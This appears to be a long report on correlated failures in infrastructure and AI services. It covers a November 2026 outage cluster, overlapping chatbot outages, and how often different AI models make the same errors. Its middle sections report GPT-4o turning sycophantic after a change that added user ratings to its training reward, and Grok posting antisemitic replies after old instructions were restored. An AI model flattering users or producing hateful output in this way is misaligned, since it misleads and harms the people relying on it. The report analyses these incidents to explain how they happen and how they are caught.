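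The Ambassador Bridge, near the tunnel, stayed open on its own generators, but by six the next morning the queue to enter Canada was four miles long because the Canadian customs post had lost its data link to headquarters. During Portugal's 2025 blackout, the civil protection authority tried to warn people by text message. *When the lights went out*, an article on the blackout's effects on health care, reports that the message reached fewer than half of the authority's contacts, compared with about 95% normally.

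A fallback that uses the failed component gives an organisation no extra time, because it stops when the main system does. Stocks help only if people can get at them without that component. On the evening of the 2003 blackout, only 9% of Detroit's petrol stations were open, because most of the others had fuel in their tanks but no power to pump it. Manual work also helps if enough staff still know how to do it. If a hospital switches from one AI note-taking service to another built on the same model, and the fault lies in the model, the second service will fail too and doctors will have to write the notes themselves.

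## November 2026: common cause or coincidence?

The Microsoft 365 outage began on 12 November 2026. By the 17th, Americans had also lost flights, access to bank accounts and Apple Pay, and many people suspected a single cause. No investigation has reported that a shared component failed. But a senator's office, a bank's chief executive and several unnamed sources have blamed AI, saying that AI models found so many flaws in existing software that organisations broke their own systems while hurrying to fix them.

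### What failed, and what each organisation blamed

Most of the entries below come from *Six days, six outages* (Kerravala, 2026), a column for the technology site SiliconANGLE. The column does not cover the National Security Agency (NSA), the American electronic intelligence agency. The NSA's explanation appears in *US Senator says recent outages show no sign of cyberattack so far* (Prokerala, 2026).

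| Date | What failed | The organisation's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 12 November | Microsoft 365, worldwide, for almost 24 hours | A latent defect in an update from July |
| 13 November | Workday, which more than 10,000 companies use for payroll and staff records | An unintended connection between its disaster-recovery systems and its live databases |
| 13 November | The US air traffic control network, halting departures nationwide | A faulty router during routine maintenance |
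| 16 November | United Airlines, whose pilots could not get final aircraft weights | None in Kerravala's account |
| 16 November | JPMorgan Chase, whose customers could not log in or move money for much of the day | A software bug in hardware systems on its own premises |
| By 17 November | Some of the NSA's internal systems | Service deteriorated during scheduled routine maintenance |
| 17 November | Apple's iCloud, Apple Pay and App Store | An internal update |

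The trouble at JPMorgan Chase, Bank of America and Wells Fargo that week could count as one failure or three, because some of the trouble at the other two banks may have resulted from the fault at JPMorgan Chase. That fault affected transfers through Zelle, a payment service that many American banks share, and customers of other banks who were sending money to or from Chase. *Outage Chaos* (Mir, 2026) adds courts to the list of failures.

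Reports also disagree about how many flights were cancelled. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs American air traffic control, counted about 12,462 cancellations, according to EconoTimes' *FAA Tallies 12,462 Flight Cancellations Amid U.S. Network Disruption* (2026). Kerravala assigns all of them to Friday 13 November. That is hard to reconcile with ABC News' *FAA ground stop live updates* (2026), which on Saturday morning put the total for Friday and Saturday together at just over 12,500. A later AFP story in Gulf News, *How a router installation in rural Arkansas brought US air travel to a standstill*, gives 16,000, which probably covers more days. These figures don't include delayed flights.

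The explanation for the grounding changed several times. On the Friday night, Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy blamed old, overloaded technology, while unnamed sources told CBS News that a network update had caused a reboot and a crash (*FAA lifts nationwide ground stop that disrupted thousands of flights*). By Saturday, Duffy was blaming a router that failed during routine maintenance (Boggs, 2026, *What caused the FAA ground stop?*). The FAA then told lawmakers that a flawed router installation in rural Arkansas had coincided with a fault on a telecommunications line. On 1 December, the FAA's contractor L3Harris blamed incompatible network equipment and asked for a software change (Ryan, 2026, *L3Harris Says It Has Identified Cause of Nationwide FAA Outage*). These accounts could all describe the same failure, which reached 17 of the FAA's 22 regional control centres.

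### The case that hurried fixes were to blame

When someone finds a security flaw in a program, its maker writes a correction, called a patch, and customers install it. AI models have made finding flaws much faster. Microsoft's monthly update fixed about 170 flaws in October 2025 and about 1,400 in October 2026, according to Wall Street Journal figures cited in *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026). Bank of America had 3,000 staff working on flaws that Anthropic's Mythos model had exposed and hired 1,000 contractors to help, according to *'A failure of implementation'* (Forlini, 2026).

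Attackers have similar models, so an organisation that delays a patch to test it leaves a known flaw open. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance told Forlini that security staff don't always have time to test every update fully. CrowdStrike also had to choose between speed and full testing for its pattern files, but in 2026 thousands of organisations faced that choice at once, with many more patches.

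The Washington Sun reported the broadest version of the claim, citing three unnamed people. They said Wall Street executives and the NSA had privately told members of Congress that the week's outages came from hurried patches, which had temporarily overwhelmed their systems. Tangermann (2026), in *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI*, presents this as an admission, but it is a second-hand account of private conversations.

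Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, was more cautious in public. His *Senate Intel Vice Chair Warner Statement on Network Outages* (2026) refers in general terms to banks, technology companies and government systems. According to Prokerala, Warner called the assessment preliminary, suggested that hurried security fixes could be straining computer networks, and did not name any affected system or establish a common cause. A spokesperson for Warner's team went further with Forlini, linking botched patches to the NSA's outage and to the "banking outages", which are two rows of the table.

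*Bank of America CEO explains what is behind recent banking tech outages* (Betz, 2026) reports that Brian Moynihan, Bank of America's chief executive, attributes the recent glitches at banks to real-time AI cybersecurity patching. He is well placed to know what happened at Bank of America but less so at JPMorgan, and his explanation reflects better on a bank than carelessness would. Nikesh Arora, who runs the security company Palo Alto Networks, blamed a "deluge of patches" for some of the outages but did not say which ones.

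### Denials and rival explanations

Officials issued two denials that are easy to confuse. The first was about a cyberattack. Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin said with "98 percent certainty" that the outages were not one. This denial is compatible with the patching account, and Mullin also blamed new technology put on top of very old computer systems, which is close to what Warner had suggested. *Sen. Mark Warner doesn't believe rogue AI …* (Walsh, 2026) reports that Warner did not suspect an AI system acting on its own either.

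The second denial, in which administration officials said the outages were not connected at all, does conflict with the patching account. *Are AI-driven outages the new normal?* (Mathis, 2026) quotes President Trump as saying "It's life". Kerravala also considers the outages unrelated, because a dormant bug, overloaded routers and a bad internal update are such different causes.

Crosscheck's unsigned fact-check *Did Bank CEOs and the NSA Tell Congress AI Patches Caused the Outages?* (2026) rates the Washington Sun's claim misleading, arguing that explanations from the FAA, JPMorgan and the NSA contradict it. This is a good objection in the FAA's case. The other two explanations are too brief to contradict the claim, because installing a patch is maintenance, and a patch can introduce a software bug or expose an old one.

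Mir, who writes for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, blames reliance on a few large cloud companies. That helps explain why Microsoft's failure reached so many people, but less about why so much failed in the same week, since JPMorgan's fault was in its own hardware systems and the FAA's was in the air traffic control network.

### How surprising is six in six days?

John Herrman of New York magazine thought the cluster was probably a "lumpy coincidence", as Mathis reports. Independent events do bunch together, and it is possible to calculate how often. Suppose that outages big enough to make national news happen independently, at a steady average rate, and that a six-day period has *a* of them on average. The probability of exactly *k* is then given by the Poisson formula:

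aᵏe⁻ᵃ / k!

At one outage a week, *a* is 6/7, or about 0.86. Adding the probabilities of six, seven, eight and so on gives about a 0.03% chance of six or more outages. At three a week, *a* is about 2.6 and the chance is about 5%. If the NSA is added to Kerravala's six outages, the chances of seven or more are about 0.003% and 1.6%.

But these are the chances for a period chosen in advance, and nobody chose 12–17 November until the outages had happened. A year contains 60 separate six-day periods, and a cluster in any of them would have prompted the same question. At three outages a week, the chance that at least one of the 60 contains six or more is

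1 − (1 − 0.047)⁶⁰ ≈ 0.94.

A cluster like this would therefore turn up in most years. At one outage a week, the same calculation gives a probability of only 1.6%, or roughly 5% if the six days can start on any date. Coincidence is therefore a much more plausible explanation at the higher outage rate. The same calculation would help assess whether the overlapping AI service outages in September 2026 were a coincidence.

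There seems to be no published count of such outages that applies the same threshold every week. The record is clearest for the rarest event, a nationwide ground stop. PBS News' *Thousands of flights canceled as airlines work to recover from nationwide ground stop* (2026) notes that this one was the first since January 2023 and the second since the attacks of September 2001, an average of about one every twelve years. Large internet providers fail more often. AWS and Cloudflare, for example, failed about a month apart in autumn 2025. If every entry in the table were as rare as a nationwide ground stop, we could rule out coincidence.

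Most of the entries are more ordinary. FOX 5 Atlanta's *What happened the last time the FAA grounded all departing flights* (2026) describes years of equipment failures and airline technology glitches in aviation alone. If 52 large organisations each had one outage a year that made national news, there would be one a week, and with 156 organisations there would be three. The United States probably has enough banks, airlines, telephone companies, online services and government agencies to reach the higher number. The records are therefore consistent with any rate from one to three a week.

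News coverage may also have lengthened the list. After millions of people lost their email and thousands of flights were grounded, a bank's login trouble was probably a bigger story than it would have been in a quiet month. If reporters cover smaller outages once a cluster has begun, the later entries are less surprising than the calculation implies.

### A common cause with no shared component

Suppose a city correctly warns that thousands of old chimneys are fire hazards, and homeowners rush to hire builders. Some builders work too fast, and a dozen chimneys collapse in a week. The chimneys have different designs, the builders work for different firms, and no chimney knocks over another. The collapses have only the warning in common.

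Hurried patching would be a common cause of this kind. People would rush to patch because they had all learned that their software has flaws and that attackers may soon find them. No shared component would have to fail. The AI models that found the flaws could work perfectly, and so could each patch on most of the computers that received it.

Hurried patching would leave different evidence from the CrowdStrike update, which crashed computers at the same instruction within hours of one another. Hurried patches would break different systems in different ways over days or weeks, and each organisation could truthfully report its own bug or failed update. The variety of causes that Kerravala lists is therefore weak evidence against the patching account, though it would be strong evidence against a single faulty file.

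Running a mix of systems would also protect organisations less. A Linux spare survived the CrowdStrike update because the file was for Windows. But if AI models are finding flaws in both systems, an organisation may rush to patch both in the same week. It could lower the risk by patching the spare only after the main system had run for some time without trouble, but this would leave the spare open to attack for longer.

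Hurried patching and coincidence could both have contributed, because patching would raise the rate of outages, which makes chance clusters more likely. Suppose outages normally happen once a week and patches cause a fifth of them. If the number of patches rises eightfold, as it did in Microsoft's monthly updates, and the outages they cause rise in proportion, the rate becomes 0.8 + 1.6 = 2.4 a week. The chance of six or more outages in a given six-day period then rises roughly 70-fold, from 0.03% to about 1.9%. The one-fifth share is invented, and Microsoft bundles many fixes into one update, so the number of installations may have risen much less than the number of fixes.

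### Which outages fit

The bank outages fit a common cause best. Moynihan and Warner's office both attribute them to patching, and Bank of America was doing enough of this work to recruit contractors. JPMorgan has said only that it had a software bug. The NSA's outage may fit too, although it was described as "scheduled" and "routine", which would be unusual for an emergency repair.

Apple's and United's outages could reflect a common cause or coincidence. Apple attributed its outage to an internal update, which may have contained security fixes or a new feature, but didn't specify which. United's outage has no explanation that can be tested.

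The other three fit badly. Microsoft's defect came in a July update that the company released over several weeks, so even if the update was a security fix, it was not a hurried one. Workday described a wrong connection between two of its own systems. In the FAA's case, sources mentioned an update to CBS News, but the agency's later findings concern a router installation and a line fault.

These three outages all began on 12 or 13 November, so patching does not explain the densest part of the cluster. The chance of three or more outages in a given two-day period is about 0.3% if outages average one a week, and 6% if they average three. A year contains many two-day periods, so the chance that this happens at least once in a year is higher. Chance is a reasonable explanation for these three unless the usual rate is very low.

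The organisations could settle much of this by publishing what they changed just before each failure, whether the change fixed a flaw that an AI model had found, and whether they had shortened their usual tests. Outsiders can look for a pattern over a longer period. Microsoft normally releases its monthly fixes on the second Tuesday, which in November 2026 was the 10th. If hurried patching is breaking systems, outages should be more common in the days after each release, especially in months with more fixes. Steinhauer expects the number of fixes to peak and then fall as organisations work through the flaws in their older software, and if patching is the cause, outages should fall too.

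## When the shared component is an AI model

AI models may have contributed to the November outages while working as intended. Models and their providers also sometimes fail, either by stopping or by giving worse answers.

### Three chatbots on one morning

On 3 September 2026, Claude, Grok and ChatGPT had overlapping outages. Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) gives most of the timeline, and CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* adds when the problems with Claude and Grok began.

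| Service | Trouble began (UTC) | Trouble ended (UTC) | The company's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 13:23 | 16:16 | An "infrastructure issue" |
| Grok | 13:30 | About 17:05 | An outage at a computing centre in Memphis, Tennessee |
| ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex | 14:43 | Fix applied at 15:17, incident closed at 16:55 | A routing error |

For about half an hour, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok were all failing for at least some users. *ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok are all down in confirmed outages* (Schoon, 2026) reports that people also complained about Google's Gemini, but Google never reported an outage. The obvious shared suppliers seemed to be working. ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call* found that AWS, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud had reported no downtime, and Cloudflare told ITPro that its services were normal.

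SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, makes Grok and rents computing to other firms. Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026) quotes the company's apology to those partners, which doesn't name them. According to Baxtel, customers of SpaceXAI's Memphis sites include Google, Anthropic, Cursor and Reflection.

Anthropic was probably one of the partners affected. It had agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month for computing at the two Memphis sites, according to a SpaceX securities filing that Willison (2026) quotes. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* (2026) lists Anthropic as the only user of the first site, and Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) lists Anthropic, Cursor and SpaceXAI as users of the second. Since Grok went down, the fault probably reached the second site.

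The most direct evidence is second-hand. In *SpaceX全面调整AI数据中心建设模式*, Yang summarises a report by The Information, writing that construction work accidentally hit a power line and that SpaceX said the outage affected Anthropic and Google. SpaceXAI's public apology mentions neither company, so the names may have come from reporters. Anthropic has not confirmed the link, and neither it nor OpenAI cited an outside source when WIRED asked about the outages.

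Anthropic's notices, reproduced in Pulsetic's *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026), are consistent with the loss of one site among several. Anthropic had identified a cause by 13:41, and it listed only its larger models as affected. It also uses computing from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so losing the Memphis site would not have stopped everything.

The timing of the outages also points to a shared cause. Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT and Claude downtime* calculates from the companies' published figures that Claude was down for about 13 hours in 90 days and ChatGPT for about 8. If a typical outage lasts two hours, Claude had six or seven in that period. The chance that one of them would begin within seven minutes before or after a given Grok outage is about 1 in 1,400. Together with the rental contract, these odds make a shared cause much more likely than coincidence.

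ChatGPT's outage is easier to explain as a coincidence. It began 80 minutes after Claude's, and OpenAI is not among the Memphis customers that Baxtel names. Under the same assumptions, a ChatGPT outage and a Claude outage would overlap by chance about once in five years. If all outages fell in the busiest third of the week, chance overlaps would be three times as common.

A cascade is also possible. ITPro reports speculation that people who had lost access to Claude and Grok moved to ChatGPT and overloaded it. The order of events fits this account, and extra traffic can expose a routing fault that would otherwise do little harm. But OpenAI's spokesperson described a routing error and did not mention a surge. Hourly traffic figures from OpenAI would help settle whether a surge contributed.

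Charlie Dai, an analyst at Forrester, told ITPro that companies should use several models and have fallback procedures. The advice is sensible, but a company that used Claude and kept Grok in reserve could have followed it and still lost both to one damaged power line. The two models have different makers and weights, so a customer comparing them would have no reason to ask where each one runs. Dai also recommended that companies map their dependencies down to the underlying infrastructure, which would have revealed the shared dependency if the providers had disclosed enough.

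SpaceXAI's first two data centres in Memphis also opened with a fraction of the backup equipment that large cloud companies install, according to Yang, so one broken part could stop a whole cluster. New managers are adding backup power and cooling, which will probably slow construction.

### Failures around the model

Other AI outages have had similarly ordinary causes. On 14 July 2026, a configuration change sent too much of ChatGPT's web traffic to a small part of the available capacity. OpenAI reversed the change, and service recovered after about 40 minutes (OpenAI, 2026). In another incident, an OpenAI configuration update was incompatible with an internal service that handled logins, causing two periods of errors in one night. Claude had a comparable failure on 14 December 2025. Anthropic's *Elevated errors across many models* (2025) attributes it to a routing mistake that caused the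 company's network to drop requests for 78 minutes.

Failures that begin at a supplier can take longer to fix. On 23 July 2026, failed maintenance at an OpenAI infrastructure provider cut off traffic to and from one region. After service first recovered, the provider's automatic defences against malicious traffic caused a second wave of disruption. The episode lasted almost seven hours, according to OpenAI (2026). An upstream provider's error also set off a Claude outage in October 2025 and exposed an unexpected problem in Anthropic's own systems (Anthropic, *Claude.ai, Claude Code, API, and console are experiencing degraded service*).

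None of these accounts lists the model's weights as a cause. The outages resemble the cloud failures at AWS and Microsoft, so the same precautions should help, including spare capacity and a quick way to undo changes.

### A model withdrawn by order

A provider can also lose permission to offer a working model. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) reports that on 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. Spare servers and a second data centre do not help in such a case. Petit and Lewis would call this a logical dependence, because the customer's access depends on a government's decision.

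Little has been documented about how dependent organisations coped. They could still use Anthropic's older models and its competitors' models. The order was also a mild test, because Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 for general use only on 9 June, and few organisations could have rebuilt important work around it in three days.

An order against a model that a company had used for a year would be more disruptive. Instructions written for one model may work badly with another, so the company would have to test a replacement before relying on it for the same work. A company that had already tested a second model could switch much sooner.

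### How ChatGPT became a flatterer

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and it began to flatter users, praise poor ideas, and encourage people's doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI explained what had happened in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

In part of its training, a model produces answers, the answers are scored, and the model's weights are adjusted to make high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The score combines several measures, called reward signals. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People often prefer answers that agree with them, and OpenAI concluded that the new signal had weakened the main one, which had been limiting flattery.

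A small change in the mix can have a large effect. Suppose the main signal gives an honest answer 8 points and a flattering one 6, while users give them 5 and 9. If user ratings make up a fraction w of the total, the scores are

honest: 8(1 − w) + 5w = 8 − 3w

flattering: 6(1 − w) + 9w = 6 + 3w.

The honest answer scores higher when w is below one third. At w = 0.2 it scores 7.4 and the flattering answer 6.6, but at w = 0.4 it scores 6.8 and the flattering answer 7.2. Training then pushes the model towards flattery. Two changes that each raise w by 0.2 could therefore be harmless separately but cause this problem when combined. These numbers are invented, but OpenAI suspected that something similar had happened, because the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested separately.

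OpenAI tested the update before release. It scored well on the company's standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI's release checks included no specific test for sycophancy, and the company decided to release it.

The trial with users was a staged release, but adding more users would not have helped it catch the fault. A crash makes a trial look bad, whereas the model's flattery improved the ratings that OpenAI was using to look for faults.

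OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and completed it the next day. By Sunday it had recognised the problem, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because the company wanted to avoid causing new problems. Users had the flattering model for up to five days.

### Old instructions in Grok

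In July 2025, the version of Grok that replies to posts on the social network X began praising Hitler and posting antisemitic remarks, though its weights had not changed. In its public apology, xAI (now SpaceXAI) explained that a software update had accidentally restored instructions it had stopped using. These told Grok to be blunt, not to worry about offending people, and to match the tone of the post it was answering, so it answered hateful posts with hateful replies.

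The instructions were active for 16 hours, from about 23:00 Pacific time on 7 July until xAI disabled the replies the following afternoon. xAI had noticed the replies that morning and begun to investigate. It also removed the old instructions. According to xAI, other services that used the same model were unaffected. Copies with identical weights behaved differently because they received different instructions, much as Linux machines running Falcon were not harmed by an update meant for Windows.

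These replies were public and shocking, so thousands of people could see that something was wrong. Sixteen hours is a long time for such a visible problem. If an update had instead made a model slightly overconfident when giving medical advice in private chats, each user would have seen only a few answers and had little to compare them with.

### A month of worse answers from Claude

Anthropic had a less noticeable failure in August and September 2025. Its report, *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), describes three overlapping faults, none of which involved a change to the model's weights.

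The first began on 5 August, when Anthropic's systems sent some requests for its Sonnet 4 model to servers set up for much longer documents. At first this affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August a routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic sent many more requests to the wrong servers, reaching 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code in this period had at least one request misdirected.

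The other two faults affected how the model produces text. A model writes one token, meaning a word or piece of a word, at a time. It assigns a probability to every possible next token, and software picks one of the likelier ones. From 25 August, a configuration error on some servers occasionally gave high probabilities to tokens that made no sense, so an English answer might contain Thai or Chinese characters. In the third fault, a shortcut for finding the likeliest tokens sometimes missed the most probable one. A change to Anthropic's code had exposed an existing defect in the compiler, the program that translates code for the chips.

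Anthropic had received complaints but at first could not tell them apart from the ones it usually received. The faults had different symptoms on different hardware, and Claude often recovered from a single bad token, which hid the damage. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations in which users had seen problems. Anthropic began fixing the routing fault on 4 September, a month after the fault appeared, and took about two more weeks to finish on every platform.

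Some arithmetic shows why ordinary tests could miss a fault of this size. Suppose a model gets 90% of test questions right, and the fault spoils half of the correct answers it touches. If it touches 0.8% of requests, the score falls to

90% × (1 − 0.008 × 0.5) = 89.64%.

On a test of 1,000 questions, chance alone typically moves the score by about one percentage point, so nobody would notice a fall of 0.36 points. The test would need about 28,000 questions for that fall to be twice the typical chance variation. When the fault affects 16% of requests, the score falls by 7.2 points, which is easy to detect with 1,000 questions. Even a very large test will miss the fault if its requests never reach the faulty servers.

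### Noticing a bad answer

The failures of August and December 2025 both included a routing mistake at Anthropic. The important difference was whether users received an answer. In August, requests reached servers that could still answer them, and Anthropic took a month to begin correcting the mistake. In December, the network dropped requests, and Anthropic corrected the mistake in 78 minutes.

A fault that worsens answers without stopping the service can also affect more requests than an outage. A service that handles a million requests a day would lose about 54,000 in a 78-minute outage. A fault that misdirects 0.8% of requests for the 24 days from 5 to 29 August would affect 192,000. Not all of the misdirected requests would get a worse answer, but users may act on a poor answer, whereas they know to try again or use a fallback when a request fails. The CrowdStrike outage disrupted hospitals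 immediately, but the crashed computers did not keep running and produce wrong doses.

Customers can run some checks themselves. A bank could ask the model 200 questions with known answers every morning and compare the score with the previous day's. If the model normally gets 90% right, chance variation is about two points, so the bank would probably notice a fall of ten points but miss a fall of one. It would also miss changes that its questions don't measure. For example, the model could answer every factual question correctly while flattering everyone who asked for advice.

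Providers are better placed because they can compare answers across all their customers. Anthropic promised more sensitive tests and said it would run them continuously on the systems that serve users. OpenAI added checks for sycophancy and said concerns about behaviour could now block a release even when the measured results were good. Letting such concerns block a release is more useful for unfamiliar faults than the sycophancy checks, since the testers who felt that GPT-4o was slightly off had noticed something that no test yet measured.

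### Undoing the change

Once a provider has found the fault, it can usually correct a hosted model without any action by customers, whereas many technicians had to visit machines in person after the CrowdStrike update. The model's instructions are the quickest part to change, so OpenAI changed them first on the Sunday night. Restoring old weights takes longer because the provider has to load them onto many servers while people are using the service.

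Staying on a fixed version protects customers from new weights, but it would not have prevented the August faults, because Sonnet 4's weights did not change. The problem was in the servers and software that ran them. Restoring a model also does not undo what people have already done with its answers. If a faulty model has written code for a month, someone has to find that code and check it.

Downloaded weights have the opposite strengths and weaknesses. The developer cannot change them remotely, so a bad update does not reach every user overnight. Organisations adopt a new version at different times, and early adopters may discover a fault before the rest switch. An order like the one in June 2026 would not remove copies already on customers' machines.

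But a fault already in the weights can last for years. The developer can publish a corrected version and a warning, but it may not know who has copies. If a tenth of the organisations still using a faulty version replaced it each month, 28% of the original users would still have it after a year. Some would also have trained the model further and would have to repeat that work on the corrected version.

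## Do different AI models make the same mistakes?

A company worried about flaws in one AI model can check its answers against another maker's model, or put a question to three models and accept the majority answer. Either method catches a mistake only if the other models don't make it too. Software engineers tested the same idea long before language models existed by having many people write the same program.

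### Twenty-seven programs for one task

In N-version programming, several people or teams separately write the same program, and a computer runs every version and accepts the majority output. Some designs stop when the versions disagree. Swedish railways, for example, used two programs to control signals and turned the lights red if the results differed.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether programs written independently also fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. They worked alone and were told not to discuss the task. Each program had to pass 200 tests before it was run on a million more.

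The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on about 1% of the tests. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times the roughly 126 expected if the programs failed independently. Eight programs failed at once on each of two tests.

About half of the faults involved more than one program. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong results in borderline cases because of rounding. Programs from both universities shared faults, so a common teacher can't explain the result. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem are simply harder for everyone, and that testing may remove unusual mistakes more easily than common ones. Supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment, and Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*,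 accused them of misstating what the experiment had done. In the 1986 paper, Knight and Leveson had claimed only that calculations that assume independence will overstate the reliability of several versions, which may still be worth having.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI models in place of students. Each of 23 models tried to write the program in three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 attempts passed the first 200 tests. At least two of these programs failed together on 429 of the million tests. If the programs had failed independently, the expected number would have been 115. Many of them made the same geometrical mistake. To check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, they calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which is sometimes larger than the smallest circle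 that contains them.

Voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 tests for single programs to 131 for groups of three. Much of this improvement came from outvoting one very bad program, which accounted for 56% of all the failures. Voting did not help when two members of a group had made the circle mistake. 27 of the 48 programs never failed, including every accepted program written with OpenAI's Codex, so choosing a good tool would have worked better than choosing three programs at random.

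### Three models and a vote

Suppose three models each give the wrong answer to 10% of yes-or-no questions, and the majority decides. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong when exactly two models err or all three do:

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028, or 2.8%.

Now suppose that a common cause makes all three wrong in 5% of cases. Each model still errs on 10% of cases overall, so it must err on about 5.3% of the remaining cases, where the errors are independent. The majority is then wrong in

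0.05 + 0.95 × (3 × 0.053² × 0.947 + 0.053³) ≈ 0.058, or 5.8%.

If the three models make identical errors, the majority is wrong 10% of the time, so voting doesn't improve accuracy. Adding models helps only with independent errors. With five models, the majority would be wrong 0.9% of the time if all errors were independent, but 5.1% of the time if some errors were shared, just as extra servers add little when they share a fault.

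Shared errors also make agreement less informative. A unanimous answer is wrong about once in 730 cases if errors are independent, but about once in 17 with the 5% common cause. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* (2026) warns that people who monitor several AI systems may take such agreement as confirmation, since no system reports a problem.

Researchers often express the loss as an effective number of votes. If N answers have errors with an average correlation of ρ, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical, they are worth about

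N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent answers. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026), a paper on competition mathematics, gives the example of eight attempts with a correlation of 0.3, which are worth 2.6. However many answers there are, they are never worth more than 1/ρ. In the example with the 5% common cause, the correlation between two models' errors is about 0.47, so even a thousand such models would be worth only about two independent ones.

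Measured correlations can be higher than that. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports on 15 small models that made rough numerical estimates. Errors from different models had a correlation of 0.59, which makes 30 answers equivalent to 1.65 independent answers. Repeated answers from one model had a correlation of 0.91, which makes 30 of them equivalent to about 1.1 independent answers.

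### The same wrong answer

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of shared mistakes. It covers more than 350 models in total, using results from two public leaderboards, which rank models by their scores on multiple-choice questions, and from a smaller test on job applications.

One study counted how often two models chose the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong. On one leaderboard, with 71 models, this happened 60% of the time. Each question had three wrong answers, so random choices among them would have matched 33% of the time. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and usually ten options per question, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

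These percentages don't measure how often two models are wrong together, so the voting example can't use them directly. Two models that are each wrong on 20% of questions might both be wrong on 4% of questions or on 20%. In either case, they could choose the same wrong answer on 60% of the questions they both get wrong.

Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, by about 2 percentage points on the smaller leaderboard and 7 on the larger. Sharing an architecture, or basic design, added about 8 points on the larger one. On the smaller leaderboard, two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average also agreed on wrong answers about 13 points more often than two average models, even when different companies had made them.

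One pair that stood out was a model from Google and one from the company Writer, which gave the same wrong answer to 99.9% of the questions that both missed. Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two. A customer who used one to check the other would have learned almost nothing, and could not have known this from the makers' names.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found even closer agreement on legal questions. The models that failed a question chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of questions, but the correct answer was often outvoted.

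Kim and colleagues also simulated hiring. Each of 20 firms picked a model at random, used it to rank the same applicants for the same job, and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of the applicants got no interviews. That share would have been 0.3% if the firms had ranked applicants at random, and 75% if they had all used the same model. Some of the 20% may have been unsuited to the job, in which case their rejections weren't mistakes.

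The link between accuracy and shared errors may have a less worrying explanation. Some test questions have a wrong official answer, and two good models will both be marked wrong for answering them correctly. If 3% of questions are like this, they make up a tenth of the errors of a model that scores 70%, but half of the errors of a model that scores 94%. The study of numerical estimates checked for this problem and found that it was not the main source of shared error, but the study used weak models, for which one would expect the problem to matter least.

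### Shared flaws or hard questions?

In a more general objection, *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) argues that a correlation is "too high" only relative to some baseline, and that the usual baselines treat all questions as equally difficult. Under those baselines, two models that both succeed on easy questions and fail on hard ones will seem to share a flaw even if they have nothing else in common. Nikhil Garg also worked on the leaderboard study, so he is partly questioning his own earlier method.

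A reanalysis of the two leaderboards used a statistical model borrowed from educational testing to estimate each question's difficulty. Most of the excess correlation disappeared, and for some pairs of AI models it became slightly negative.

Jo and colleagues then showed that this correction can hide real similarity. When they analysed only OpenAI's models, those models no longer appeared correlated, because the analysis classed the questions they all missed as hard. The correlation among OpenAI's models reappeared when they added models from other companies, some of which could answer those questions. They also proved that a sufficiently flexible baseline can make any pattern of results look independent. They could not determine whether the models on the smaller leaderboard are independent or so alike that the method can't detect their similarity.

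Hard questions can undermine a majority vote as much as a shared flaw can. Suppose a fifth of all questions are hard, three models each miss half of the hard ones independently, and none ever misses an easy one. Each model is wrong on 10% of questions. The majority is wrong on half of the hard questions, so it is also wrong on 10% overall, and the vote is no more accurate than a single model. Knight and Leveson made the same point about users of software, for whom "it does not matter why programs fail on the same input".

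The cause does matter when choosing a remedy. If a question is hard for every model, adding one from another maker won't help much. But if the models fail because they all learned from the same sources, one trained on different sources might succeed.

### Forecasts and trades

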